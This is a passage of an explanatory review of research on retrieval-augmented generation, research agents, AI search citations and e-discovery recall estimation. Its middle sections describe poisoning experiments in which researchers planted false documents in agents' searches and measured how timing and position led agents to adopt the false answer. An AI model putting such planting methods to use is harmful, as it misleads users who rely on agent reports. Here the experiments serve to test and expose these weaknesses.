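| Adaptive | 15 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0.88 |

The adaptive method adds sentences to a chunk while they stay on the same subject, up to about 500 words. According to the researchers, it helped because surgeons tend to write an instruction, its timing and its exceptions together, as in the advice to start rinsing the nose with saline once the splints are out, but not during active bleeding. Fixed-size chunks tended to cut off such qualifications, and grouping by topic sometimes separated the exception from the rule.

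For accuracy, only the difference between the adaptive and fixed-size methods was statistically significant, and where the chunks were cut may not explain all of it. The adaptive chunks also had short generated headings, which could help a search find them. They could also be longer than the fixed-size chunks, which the paper's main description limits to 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. Because the system retrieved five chunks either way, the adaptive method may have given the model more text.

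Missing text doesn't explain every error either. Grouping by topic divided the whole reference document into just six chunks, of which the system retrieved five. Unless the prompt limit of about 6,000 tokens cut them short, the model received most of the document and still gave only nine fully accurate answers. (It was Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is now very old.)

*Adaptive Chunking* (de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero, 2026) provides the closest evidence for legal texts, using 33 legal, technical and social-science documents. Its system tries several chunking methods on each document and keeps the one that scores best on measures such as whether paragraphs and tables stay whole. With this system, the model answered 65 of 99 questions and declined the rest for lack of context. It answered 49 with either a widely used default splitter or one chunk per page.

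The answers it did give scored 78% for correctness, against 70% and 73%. If refusals count as zero, the scores fall to about 51%, against 35% and 36%, and the gap widens. The abstract's figures for correctness, 72% against 62–64%, average correctness with a retrieval score. The same model, GPT-4.1, wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers, so these scores are less convincing than the doctors' ratings.

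More elaborate chunking doesn't always help. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on several datasets, using a language model to grade answers from 1 to 5. On questions about novels, the methods' average scores ranged from 2.50 to 3.65, and fixed-size chunks got 3.30. On SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia questions, all methods scored between 4.44 and 4.58, and fixed-size chunks got 4.57. Those chunks took less than a second to make, while one method that relied on a language model took over 17 hours and got the same score. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer, 2026) also found no benefit from grouping similar sentences in 13 student theses, although 44% of its faithfulness measurements produced no score.

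Test sets can make chunking look less important than it is. In *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026), cutting at changes of meaning beat fixed-size cutting when chunks were 16 tokens long. The advantage disappeared at 32 tokens, because most of the test passages then fitted into a single chunk and were not cut at all. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that chunk size correlated moderately with success when the task was to find the right place in one long document, but only weakly when it was to find the right document in a collection. A developer whose users ask about long contracts should give more weight to tests of finding the right place within a document.

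### Equal averages, different answers

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. The two simpler methods in de Moura Júnior and colleagues' test each answered 49 of 99 questions correctly. The overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 49 questions, and the paper doesn't report it.

The same arithmetic applies to any two settings with equal accuracy. If both get a share *p* of questions right, the share on which one is right and the other wrong can be anything from zero to this maximum:

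maximum disagreement = 2 × the smaller of p and 1 − p

Bennani and Moslonka found that overlap between chunks changed the share of exact matches by no more than 0.001. This average doesn't show whether almost every answer stayed the same or many improved while as many got worse. Two overlap settings that are each 90% accurate could give different answers to up to 20% of questions.

Stepanyan and McDermott (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency*, show that opposite effects of chunk size can cancel out in overall results, at least for retrieved passages. For 250 medical queries of ten kinds, they had a language model choose the more helpful of two passages retrieved with different chunk sizes. Over all queries, size hardly mattered, with each size from 64 to 2,048 tokens winning between 48.4% and 51.6% of comparisons. But exam-style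 questions did best with 128-token chunks and steadily worse with larger ones, while scientific queries kept improving up to 2,048 tokens. A hospital that chose its chunk size from the overall figures would see no reason to prefer small or large chunks, and either choice would give one group of its users worse passages.

The study judged passages rather than answers, so it doesn't show how many conclusions would change. A developer can measure that by running the same questions with two chunk sizes and reading the answers that differ. An answer key is needed only to judge which of the differing answers are correct. The comparison will miss any question where both answers leave out the same exception.

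## Research agents given the same studies in a different order

A research agent's early findings can steer the rest of its search. Suppose an agent is checking whether a drug works. If the first study it opens is favorable, it may search for more trials like it, open the favorable ones and stop. Its report can describe every study accurately and still mislead because of selection bias, since the studies it read are not a fair sample of those it could have read.

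Stopping early can cause the bias by itself. In an invented collection, half the studies support a claim and score +1, and half oppose it and score −1. An agent opens studies at random, stopping after the first if that study supports the claim and after the second otherwise. Half of its searches end with one supporting study and an average of 1. A quarter end with one study of each kind and an average of 0, and a quarter end with two opposing studies and an average of −1. Over many searches, the mean of these averages is 0.25, while the collection's mean is 0.

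Real agents do seem to go wrong early. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced failed runs back to the first error the agent couldn't recover from. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, about 78% of failures began with a poor search direction. When the researchers ran each question five times, the average overlap between the runs' queries fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. On two other question sets, the overlap stayed above 0.54, so the divergence depends heavily on the question.

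Their remedy is to run up to five separate searches from different hypotheses, then compare the evidence. With one model, this raised accuracy on a subset of BrowseComp from 46.7% to 60%, though taking the most confident answer from five ordinary runs gave 58.3%.

### One pool, two orders

An experimenter has to fix the available documents and change only their order to isolate the effect of what an agent sees first. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a candidate pool of documents chosen in advance for each question. Each document has an evidence score from −1 to 1, and the sign shows which side the document supports. A fair search should recover the average score of the whole pool.

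The researchers compared this value with the plain average over the documents the agent read. They also measured ranking sensitivity, or how far an estimate moves when the search tool lists the supporting documents first instead of the opposing ones.

The medical questions came from MS2, a dataset built from systematic reviews. A study's score is the probability that it reports a significant increase in an outcome, minus the probability that it reports a significant decrease. The score doesn't reflect the size of the effect or whether an increase is good for patients.

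Two language models searched pools of about 16 studies for each of 200 questions, over four rounds. The plain average differed from the pool average by 0.17 on a two-point scale, and reversing the order of the studies shifted the plain average by 0.24. In a separate analysis of another 200 questions, the shift was only about 0.04, so it's unclear how much order matters for medical reviews.

The effect was larger on debatable claims. Xiao and colleagues took Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, and replaced its web search with a tool that served documents from PERSPECTRUM, a dataset that labels documents as supporting or undermining a claim. The agent worked on 36 claims, three times in each of two orders, for a total of 216 runs. After two documents, the plain average differed from the pool average by 0.57, and reversing the order changed the plain average by 0.58.

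Each pair of runs began with the same query and used the same random draws. By the fourth round, 64% of the pairs had different queries and 75% had read different sequences of documents. A sequence counted as different if even one document differed, and about two thirds of the documents still matched position by position. The researchers chose how strongly the order influenced the agent's selection, so the test shows the effect a one-sided ranking can have, which may be larger than that of an ordinary search engine.

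### Weighting what the agent read

If software records how likely the agent was to open each document, an auditor can correct for the selection. Suppose a pool contains two studies, scored +1 and −1, so its average is 0. The agent opens only one, and it picks the favorable study with probability 0.9. Over many searches, the uncorrected average score of the opened studies is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

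The correction divides the opened study's score by the number of studies times the probability of opening that study. The favorable study gives 1 / (2 × 0.9) = 0.56, and the unfavorable one gives −1 / (2 × 0.1) = −5. The −5 comes up one time in ten and cancels the other results, so the estimate averages to the correct value of 0. But no single search gives an answer near 0, and −5 is outside the scale.

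Xiao and colleagues steady the estimate in two ways. Before the search, a model predicts the score of every document in the pool, and the correction then applies only to the prediction errors:

estimate = average prediction + average over rounds of (score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)

Here N is the number of documents in the pool, p is the probability of opening that document in that round, and s is the probability that the search reaches that round. Dividing by s corrects for searches that stop early. The average is over the maximum number of rounds, and rounds the agent never reaches count as zero.

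They also use shrinkage, meaning they keep only part of the correction. The table shows both steps applied to the two-study pool, with invented predictions of 0.8 and −0.8.

| Estimate | Agent opens the favorable study (9 in 10) | Agent opens the unfavorable study (1 in 10) | Average over many searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted | 0.56 | −5 | 0 |
| Weighted, with predictions | 0.11 | −1 | 0 |
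| Same, keeping half of the correction | 0.06 | −0.5 | 0 |

With shrinkage, the final estimate is right on average only if the predictions are. If the predictions had averaged 0.4 instead of 0, keeping half of the correction would have left an average error of 0.2.

With both steps, the public agent's error fell from 0.57 to 0.23 and its ranking sensitivity from 0.58 to 0.07. The gains were smaller on the medical questions, where the error fell from 0.174 to 0.158 and the sensitivity from 0.24 to 0.15. Without shrinkage, the correction made the medical estimates worse than the plain average, with an error of 0.189.

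### How much the correction adds to a prediction

Most of the improvement on the public agent came from the predictions. Averaging the predicted scores and ignoring the search gave an error of 0.24, compared with 0.23 for the full method. The ranking sensitivity of this average was zero because it used nothing the agent read. Some of the full method's stability also comes from keeping only half of the correction, which automatically halved the sensitivity from 0.149 to 0.075.

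A longer test, with up to ten rounds on 36 claims, was less favorable to the method. In the table, the fixed value is the average from a separate set of claims, and "wrong direction" means the estimate and the pool average fell into different categories (positive, neutral or negative).

| Estimate | Error | Ranking sensitivity | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of documents read | 0.41 | 0.96 | 42% |
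| One fixed value for every claim | 0.28 | 0 | 39% |
| Plain average pulled toward the fixed value | 0.24 | 0.24 | 39% |
| Full method | 0.31 | 0.16 | 52% |

Using the same constant for every claim and set of documents gave a lower error than the full method. The full method had a lower error than the plain average but got the direction wrong more often.

Xiao and colleagues made 28 further comparisons with a simpler form of shrinkage that doesn't use the selection probabilities. At equal error, their method was less sensitive to order in ten cases and more sensitive in none. At equal sensitivity, its error was lower in three cases and higher in ten. The rest showed no clear difference. Using the probabilities therefore makes results more stable in some settings, but often less accurate.

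The method also requires the agent to have some chance of opening every document in the pool. A fixed top-k cutoff can leave many documents with no chance, and then the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. In one simulation with no randomness in the selection, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the pool on average. The other 96.4% could all score −1 or all score 1, so the range covers about 1.93 of the scale's two points. The range contained the true value every time, but it was too wide to be of much use.

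Commercial agents pose a more basic problem, because their records don't include these probabilities. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, had to reconstruct commercial agents' steps from their web pages, and Grok's page didn't show the planning steps. Developers can get more detailed records through a provider's programming interface. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, saved the queries, returned addresses and citations of agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models. For the OpenAI agent, they also saved the pages it opened and the terms it looked up within them. These records show what an agent chose, but not how likely it was to choose something else. The open web also has no fixed pool whose average an auditor could try to recover.

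### Why a corrected estimate can't measure the effect of the search

Suppose the search tool in the two-study example reverses its preference, so that the agent opens the unfavorable study with probability 0.9. The plain average over many searches changes from 0.8 to −0.8, and this difference of 1.6 is the effect of the ranking on what the agent reads. The weighted estimate averages 0 in both cases, so it doesn't show this effect.

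Xiao and colleagues prove that the same holds for any estimate that recovers the pool average under every search method, because two estimates with the same expected value differ by zero on average. So if two corrected estimates agree, a developer can't conclude that the ranking had little effect on the agent's reading.

Measuring that effect takes paired runs, which repeat a search with one part changed. The researchers ran two models on 200 medical questions. They varied whether the agent chose the documents or the software picked them at random, and whether the agent decided when to stop or the search ran for ten rounds. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 4,800 runs. Agents that could decide when to stop did so after about five rounds.

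The effect of the agent's document choices on a given question was fairly repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement between repeats. The effect of stopping was much less repeatable, at 0.10. Early stopping didn't push the evidence on a given question in a consistent direction here, though it can bias a search. Differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects of document choice (rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24), as the proof would suggest. The paper reports how repeatable the effects were but not their average size, so it doesn't show how far the agents' choices moved the evidence.

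### One planted document

All of these results concern an average of document scores, which the researchers call the "evidential conclusion". The public agent also wrote reports, but Xiao and colleagues didn't score the verdicts in them. In a report, an agent might describe the evidence as mixed after reading two supporting documents, or give a large trial more weight than a small one. A shift in the average therefore needn't change the verdict, as with the fact-checker whose verdicts mostly held steady while its documents changed.

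In *DRNoise* (2026), by contrast, a single extra document changed most of the answers. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from certificate and delivery records, and two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier. The researchers then added a short trade-publication article that named a different supplier, and changed nothing else.

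Four of the five models solved 82% to 96% of the tasks without the false document. Adding the document lowered their accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 82% to 16% and gave the planted answer on 80% of the tasks it had solved without it.

The true records were still available, and GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one of them in every task. But it searched 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers skipped the search and gave it all the records together with the false document, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly. The model could usually reject the false claim when it had all the records, so much of the damage probably came from ending the search too soon.

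The paper includes a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to disprove a false claim, and before each one there is a probability s that it stops and accepts the claim. Then:

probability of the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 20% and the agent needs five searches to find the records, it gives the false answer 67% of the time, even if it always answers correctly once it has them. A larger search budget doesn't prevent these errors, because the agent has already stopped searching.

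Early stopping doesn't explain every failure. In one run, the planted document named Rook Machining as a supplier with no late deliveries. The agent retrieved a record of a Rook shipment that was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06, retrieved it again two searches later, and still answered Rook Machining.

Instructions helped somewhat. In a single set of runs, telling GPT-5.4 to verify its answer against the evidence raised correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. Telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised them to 67, but that instruction was written with this kind of false document in mind. The tasks also favor the false document, because it alone states an answer outright. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, the model got 63 right.

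### When order matters and when timing does

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested full reports on 100 research tasks. They planted documents that supported a false conclusion and counted only reports that endorsed that conclusion as their own. Across six combinations of software and model, no report endorsed it without a planted document, and 54.7% did with one. The position of the planted documents in the search results hardly mattered, with the share at 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last.

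This result appears to conflict with the ranking experiments because order had different effects in the two setups. The agent in *Search Shapes Conclusions* opened one document per search, so the order influenced which documents it read. The systems that Zhu and colleagues tested received ten results per search by default, so they could receive a planted document even when it was at the bottom of the list.

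Citations show a similar pattern. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 cited 85% of the documents that first appeared at the top of its search results and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. The researchers then swapped two documents that supported the same fact, kept the rest of the search record identical and had the model write its answer again. The higher position raised the chance of a citation by only 7.9 percentage points, and had no effect in a further test. Order therefore seems to matter mostly when it determines what the agent reads.

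Timing had a larger effect. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the document was present from the start, and 85.5% did when it arrived just before the writing began, too late for further research to contradict it. Zhan and colleagues found what seems like the opposite pattern in six agents, which drew mostly on material from early in the search and used less of what they found later, even when it was more relevant. But the study measured how much of its own findings an agent used over a whole search, and a document inserted right before the final step may get unusual attention.

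### Which conclusions are fragile

A conclusion that depends on one document is very fragile. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a research agent questions that each had one scientific paper as the answer, and changed only the retriever. The agent named the right paper 81% of the time with BM25 and 49% of the time with ReasonIR, an embedding-based retriever trained for questions that need reasoning. The researchers attribute the gap to the agent's habit of searching with strings of keywords, which suit BM25.

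When a conclusion depends on many documents, whether their order can reverse it depends on how evenly they divide. Suppose an agent reads four studies from a pool of 16, about the average pool size in the medical test, and each study counts as 1 if it supports a claim and −1 if it opposes it. If 15 studies support the claim and one opposes it, any four will average at least 0.5, so no order can reverse the direction. If 12 support it and four oppose it, the whole pool averages 0.5, but an agent that read the four opposing studies would get −1.

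Minority evidence can also go unused after an agent has found it. Zhan and colleagues took the passages that agents had retrieved and grouped them by content. Among the most relevant groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. A point that appears in only a few passages is thus somewhat more likely to be left out, even when the search finds it.

Some conclusions barely depend on which sources an agent uses. Sharma and Suchdev had their two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet in 36 runs. Pairs of reports from the Anthropic-based agent shared on average only 5% of their cited sources. Yet whenever a report from either agent named one company as more resilient, that company was Microsoft.

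When the prompt asked for special attention to growth, four reports from the OpenAI-based agent ranked Microsoft higher and two from the Anthropic-based agent ranked Alphabet higher. In these reports, the OpenAI-based agent weighed growth against risk or predictability, while the Anthropic-based agent looked at how fast each company was growing. More documents might not settle this kind of disagreement, because the agents applied different standards.

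A developer can test whether a conclusion is fragile by changing the search and comparing the written verdicts. One pair of runs isn't enough, because an agent's reports vary a good deal even when nothing is changed. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports on a commercial agent that received the same prompt ten times. The median overlap in cited sources between pairs of reports was just over 1%. Even with the search record held fixed, Selvam and Ghosh found that 15% of decisions about whether to cite a source changed when the model wrote the answer again. A developer who runs each order several times can check whether reversing the order changes the verdict more often than repeating the same order does.

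Outsiders can do only part of this with a commercial product. Zhu and colleagues couldn't configure how Gemini Deep Research searched, so they supplied their false documents as local sources and left its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and in 54% when given three.

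## What AI search engines cite and what their users check

Outsiders can't change one part of a commercial product's search and rerun it, but they can put the same questions to several products and compare the answers. Huang, Goyal and colleagues did this in *Answer Bubbles* (2026) with 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, Perplexity's search with Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's ordinary results, and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above those results.

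GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast are no longer current, and the researchers couldn't tell which version of Google's Gemini wrote the overviews. The queries date from around 2018. The figures therefore describe a few products at one point in time, and newer versions may cite sources quite differently.

| System | Queries with at least one source | Sources per query (mean) | Encyclopedias and reference | Social media and forums |
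|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 97.0% | 3.2 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| AI Overviews | 57.8% | 4.0 | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Perplexity with Grok | 74.5% | 5.7 | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Google's ordinary results | 99.8% | 9.3 | 11.0% | 13.4% |

The last two columns give each category's share of the cited sites. The paper also gives a mean of 7.0 sources for AI Overviews. The two figures are consistent if the 4.0 includes queries without an overview as zeros.

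Huang and colleagues then compared the 100 sites that each system cited most. GPT-4o-mini's list overlapped 25% with the list from Google's ordinary results and 24% with the list from AI Overviews, while Google's two lists overlapped 68%. Each percentage is the number of sites on both lists divided by the number of different sites on either list, so 25% means that two lists shared 40 sites, and 68% means that they shared 81.

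Two systems can rely on the same popular sites and still cite different pages for the same question. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared sources query by query and found an average overlap of 18% between AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results. Each returned about nine sources, so they had roughly three in common. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which covered 55,393 trending queries, 29.8% of the sites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results. The sites cited in overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page.

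### Cited sources and the wording of answers

A long list of citations can make an answer look more broadly sourced than it is. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate how well each cited page supported each statement. Social media and forum pages cited in AI Overviews scored 22 percentage points below the average for all sources in the same answer. The overall average was about 45%, so these pages supported roughly half as much of the answer as a typical source. The researchers conclude that Google cites such pages but takes little from them.

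Some of this gap may come from the method. The researchers cut each page into blocks of about 100 words and scored the page by its best-matching block, which gives long pages more chances to match. When they averaged the scores of all the blocks instead, the disadvantage of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 22 points to one. They don't report the same check for social media and forums, where many posts are short. A low score also doesn't show that the model ignored a page, because a page that supplied one important statement would score low too.

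GPT-4o-mini also hedged less when it searched. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from 2.5% of its words to 1.5%. The share was only 1.0% in AI Overviews, but a different model writes those in a much terser style, so search alone may not explain the lower figure. The share was 2.2% for Perplexity and Grok, so search doesn't always reduce hedging as much as it did for GPT-4o-mini.

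Words of certainty, such as "always" and "never", also became rarer, by about 30% in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 50% in AI Overviews. Hedges declined by a larger percentage, so the answers became less tentative but not more emphatic. Some of the decline in hedging may be justified, since a model that has just read a relevant page has less reason to hedge. Huang and colleagues suspect that the answers are more confident than their sources warrant, but they didn't measure how much the sources hedged.

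### Health, AI-written pages and elections

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care and rated the answers by hand. Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of the queries. For 22% it showed both an overview and a featured snippet, which is a passage taken from a single web page, and the two were inconsistent with each other in 33% of those cases. Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets included any medical safeguard. The researchers found no evidence that overviews adopted the positive or negative slant of a question.

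Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked how often AI search engines cite pages that AI wrote. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could extract the text of 19,154, and a detection program classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, and lowest for ChatGPT, at 7.3%. (ChatGPT's percentage appears to include pages the researchers couldn't read. Without them it would be nearer 10%.)

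In a test, the detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-generated, but it missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, so the true share is probably higher than 16%. AI-written pages can be accurate, and the audit didn't check whether these were. But if several of them repeat the same model's mistake, they could make the evidence look more independent than it is.

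The clearest evidence of skew in searches about elections comes from conventional search engines. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sent automated browsers to four search engines in the week before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They used neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", and collected 4,358 pages of results. Among the political groups mentioned in Google's European results, the radical right's share was 30 percentage points higher than in the polls and 17 points higher than in news coverage, so media attention explains only part of the excess. The count covers mentions in headlines and web addresses, including critical mentions.

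The study collected only about 200 chatbot answers, and ChatGPT answered without web access, so its answers aren't evidence about retrieval. Microsoft's Copilot could search the web, and it was the only system in the European audit that didn't mention the radical right more than any other group. An AI search engine might pick up a skew from the results it retrieves, but this audit includes too few chatbot answers to show whether it does.

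### Different sources, similar answers

Differences in sources matter most when they change what the answer tells the reader. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, put 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and five AI systems, and used a language model to identify the main ideas in the results. On average, the AI systems covered 71% to 78% of the ideas for each query, and ordinary search covered 78%. AI Overviews collected about two months apart shared 18% of their pages, but their coverage barely changed. As in the fact-checking experiment, the different pages probably said much the same thing.

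Even with equal coverage, an AI answer and the ordinary results for the same query had only 60% to 68% of their ideas in common. Like research agents' reports, the answers also varied between runs. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions that allowed only "yes", "no" or a mixed answer, 9% to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes, depending on the system. This happened even though the researchers had set the models' randomness to its minimum where they could control it.

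An audit that collects one answer from each engine can therefore mistake ordinary variation for a difference between engines. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) measured this variation with 200 questions that call for a list. In July 2026, they sent each question to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for a total of 60,000 requests. Two answers from the same engine to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical lists in the same order, two answers from the same engine averaged 0.69 and answers from different engines averaged 0.51, so the engines did differ, but less than single answers would suggest.

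The cited sources explained little of the variation among answers from the same engine. ChatGPT answers differed even when they shared a search query and cited the same sites. Pairs of such answers had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for all pairs of ChatGPT answers.

Some differences between engines were stable. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every answer, while Perplexity named the same three sports in all 100 of its answers and never mentioned Kambala. Comparing engines exposed an omission that no single answer would have revealed. But the comparison can't show whether Perplexity's search failed to find a page about Kambala, or found one and the model left the sport out.

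Citations can't settle that question, because they show only part of what the model received. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the search logs behind about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's models listed a median of ten pages per answer and cited a median of five. For GPT-4o, both medians were two, but 7% of its citations didn't appear in its logs, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removes from the logs most of the pages that the model read but didn't cite. Even a complete log of visited pages would leave out those that the search ranked too low for the model to open.

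### How often users check

Few users open the pages that an AI answer cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 12,593 Google searches that produced an AI summary. Users clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to those results pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to results pages without a summary.

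The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Pew collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April and recorded only the first three links in each, so it may have missed clicks on later links. It may also have missed clicks on sources that were no longer cited when it repeated the search, because the pages cited in AI Overviews change so much over time. Even if the true figure were several times higher, hardly anyone would be checking the sources.

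Google tends to produce summaries for longer queries and questions, so the gap between 8% and 15% doesn't by itself show the effect of the summaries. Better evidence comes from a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite. In that experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and users weren't more satisfied with their searches.

People who did check would find errors fairly often. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. Reports by research agents can be much worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models, and more than 94% of the links worked for 12 of them. But the share of claims that passed a check against the cited source ranged from 24% for the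 weakest model to 77% for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5.

Citations may also reassure people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people in March 2024 to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Some saw relevant links, and others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

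Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but only by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. In their analysis, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making those citations random lowered it by 0.27. They also treated roughly 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The gain from relevant citations is more convincing than the gain from random ones.

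Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number, which displayed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. That is far more often than Pew's users clicked, but looking at an address takes less effort than reading a page, and people in an experiment may be more careful than usual.

People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. This is a correlation, and the researchers think people check answers they already doubt. Checking seemed to teach participants little about the chatbot, because those who looked at a random citation didn't trust its later answers any less.

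## Recall samples and elusion tests in litigation

To find out what an AI system's search missed, an auditor has to read documents that the search didn't return. Checking every page the answer cites is not enough. Researchers and lawyers have read such documents since at least the 1980s, usually in a random sample because there are too many to read in full.

The best-known early case is Blair and Maron's (1985) experiment on train-accident files, reported in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. Lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. The collection contained just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The search program was IBM's STAIRS, which finds documents that contain chosen words or combinations of words.

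The two main defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned each request into queries. The lawyer who made the request graded the results and could ask the paralegals to search again. A search ended only when that lawyer stated in writing that they believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Measuring what the searches had missed was harder. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of 500 documents would have contained fewer than ten relevant ones, too few for a useful estimate. Blair and Maron therefore drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. When the lawyers graded these samples, they thought they were looking at more search results, so they had no reason to defend their earlier work.

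This method doesn't count relevant documents outside the chosen parts, so the recall figures are upper limits. The average of 20% covers 40 requests, with individual figures from 2.8% to 78.7%. (The researchers used the other 11 requests to check the sampling and the grading.)

Who ran the searches seemed to make little difference. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance. Word searching assumes that users can foresee which words appear in the relevant documents but not in the others, and Blair and Maron blame this assumption for the low recall. They also tested whether the lawyers were mistaking high precision for high recall. Precision was 85.4% when the first results satisfied the lawyer and 79% overall, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

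Later tests of keyword searches mostly found low recall too. The 2020 chapter by Grossman and Cormack cites average recall of 57%, 22% and 24% from three successive years of a US government evaluation. It also cites a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

### The three groups that active learning leaves

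STAIRS users had to guess the right words. In continuous active learning, now the most common form of TAR, software infers them from reviewers' decisions. *Continuous Active Learning for TAR* (Grossman and Cormack, 2016) demonstrates this on 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. The task is to find every message about Apple, the computer company.

The reviewer starts with the word "apple". The software returns a message about the addresses of Apple executives, which the reviewer marks relevant, and another from a person named Jo A Apple, which the reviewer marks not relevant. From these decisions, the software might infer that "Steve Jobs" suggests a message is relevant and "Mrs. Apple" suggests it is not. Some inferences are wrong. For example, because a relevant message mentions TechNet, the software brings up another about TechNet and broadband. When the reviewer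 marks that message not relevant, the software gives "TechNet" less weight.

In this process, people keep reading documents as long as enough relevant ones turn up, whereas a top-k rule fixes the number in advance.

A finished review leaves three groups of documents: those reviewers accepted as relevant, those they rejected, and those nobody opened, which lawyers call the null set. Relevant documents may remain in the null set because the software ranked them too low, or in the rejected group because a reviewer misjudged them.

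People often misjudge which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack's 2020 chapter cites two studies of manual review in which people recognized, on average, 59% and 50% of the relevant documents. In the first study, the figures ranged from 25% to 80%.

### Recall from the unopened documents alone

An elusion test samples only the unopened group. A reviewer reads the sample, and the share of relevant documents in it is the estimated elusion rate. Recall then follows from this formula:

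estimated recall = accepted / (accepted + unopened × elusion rate)

Here "accepted" and "unopened" are the numbers of documents in those groups. If reviewers accepted 270 documents and the sample suggests that 30 relevant ones remain unopened, estimated recall is 270 out of 300, or 90%. Grossman and Cormack give this method in their 2016 guide.

In an article for ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, consultant Douglas Forrest uses an invented collection of 5,000,000 documents to show how far off the estimate can be. Forrest has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, and plaintiffs usually want more extensive sampling, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

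| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unopened | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
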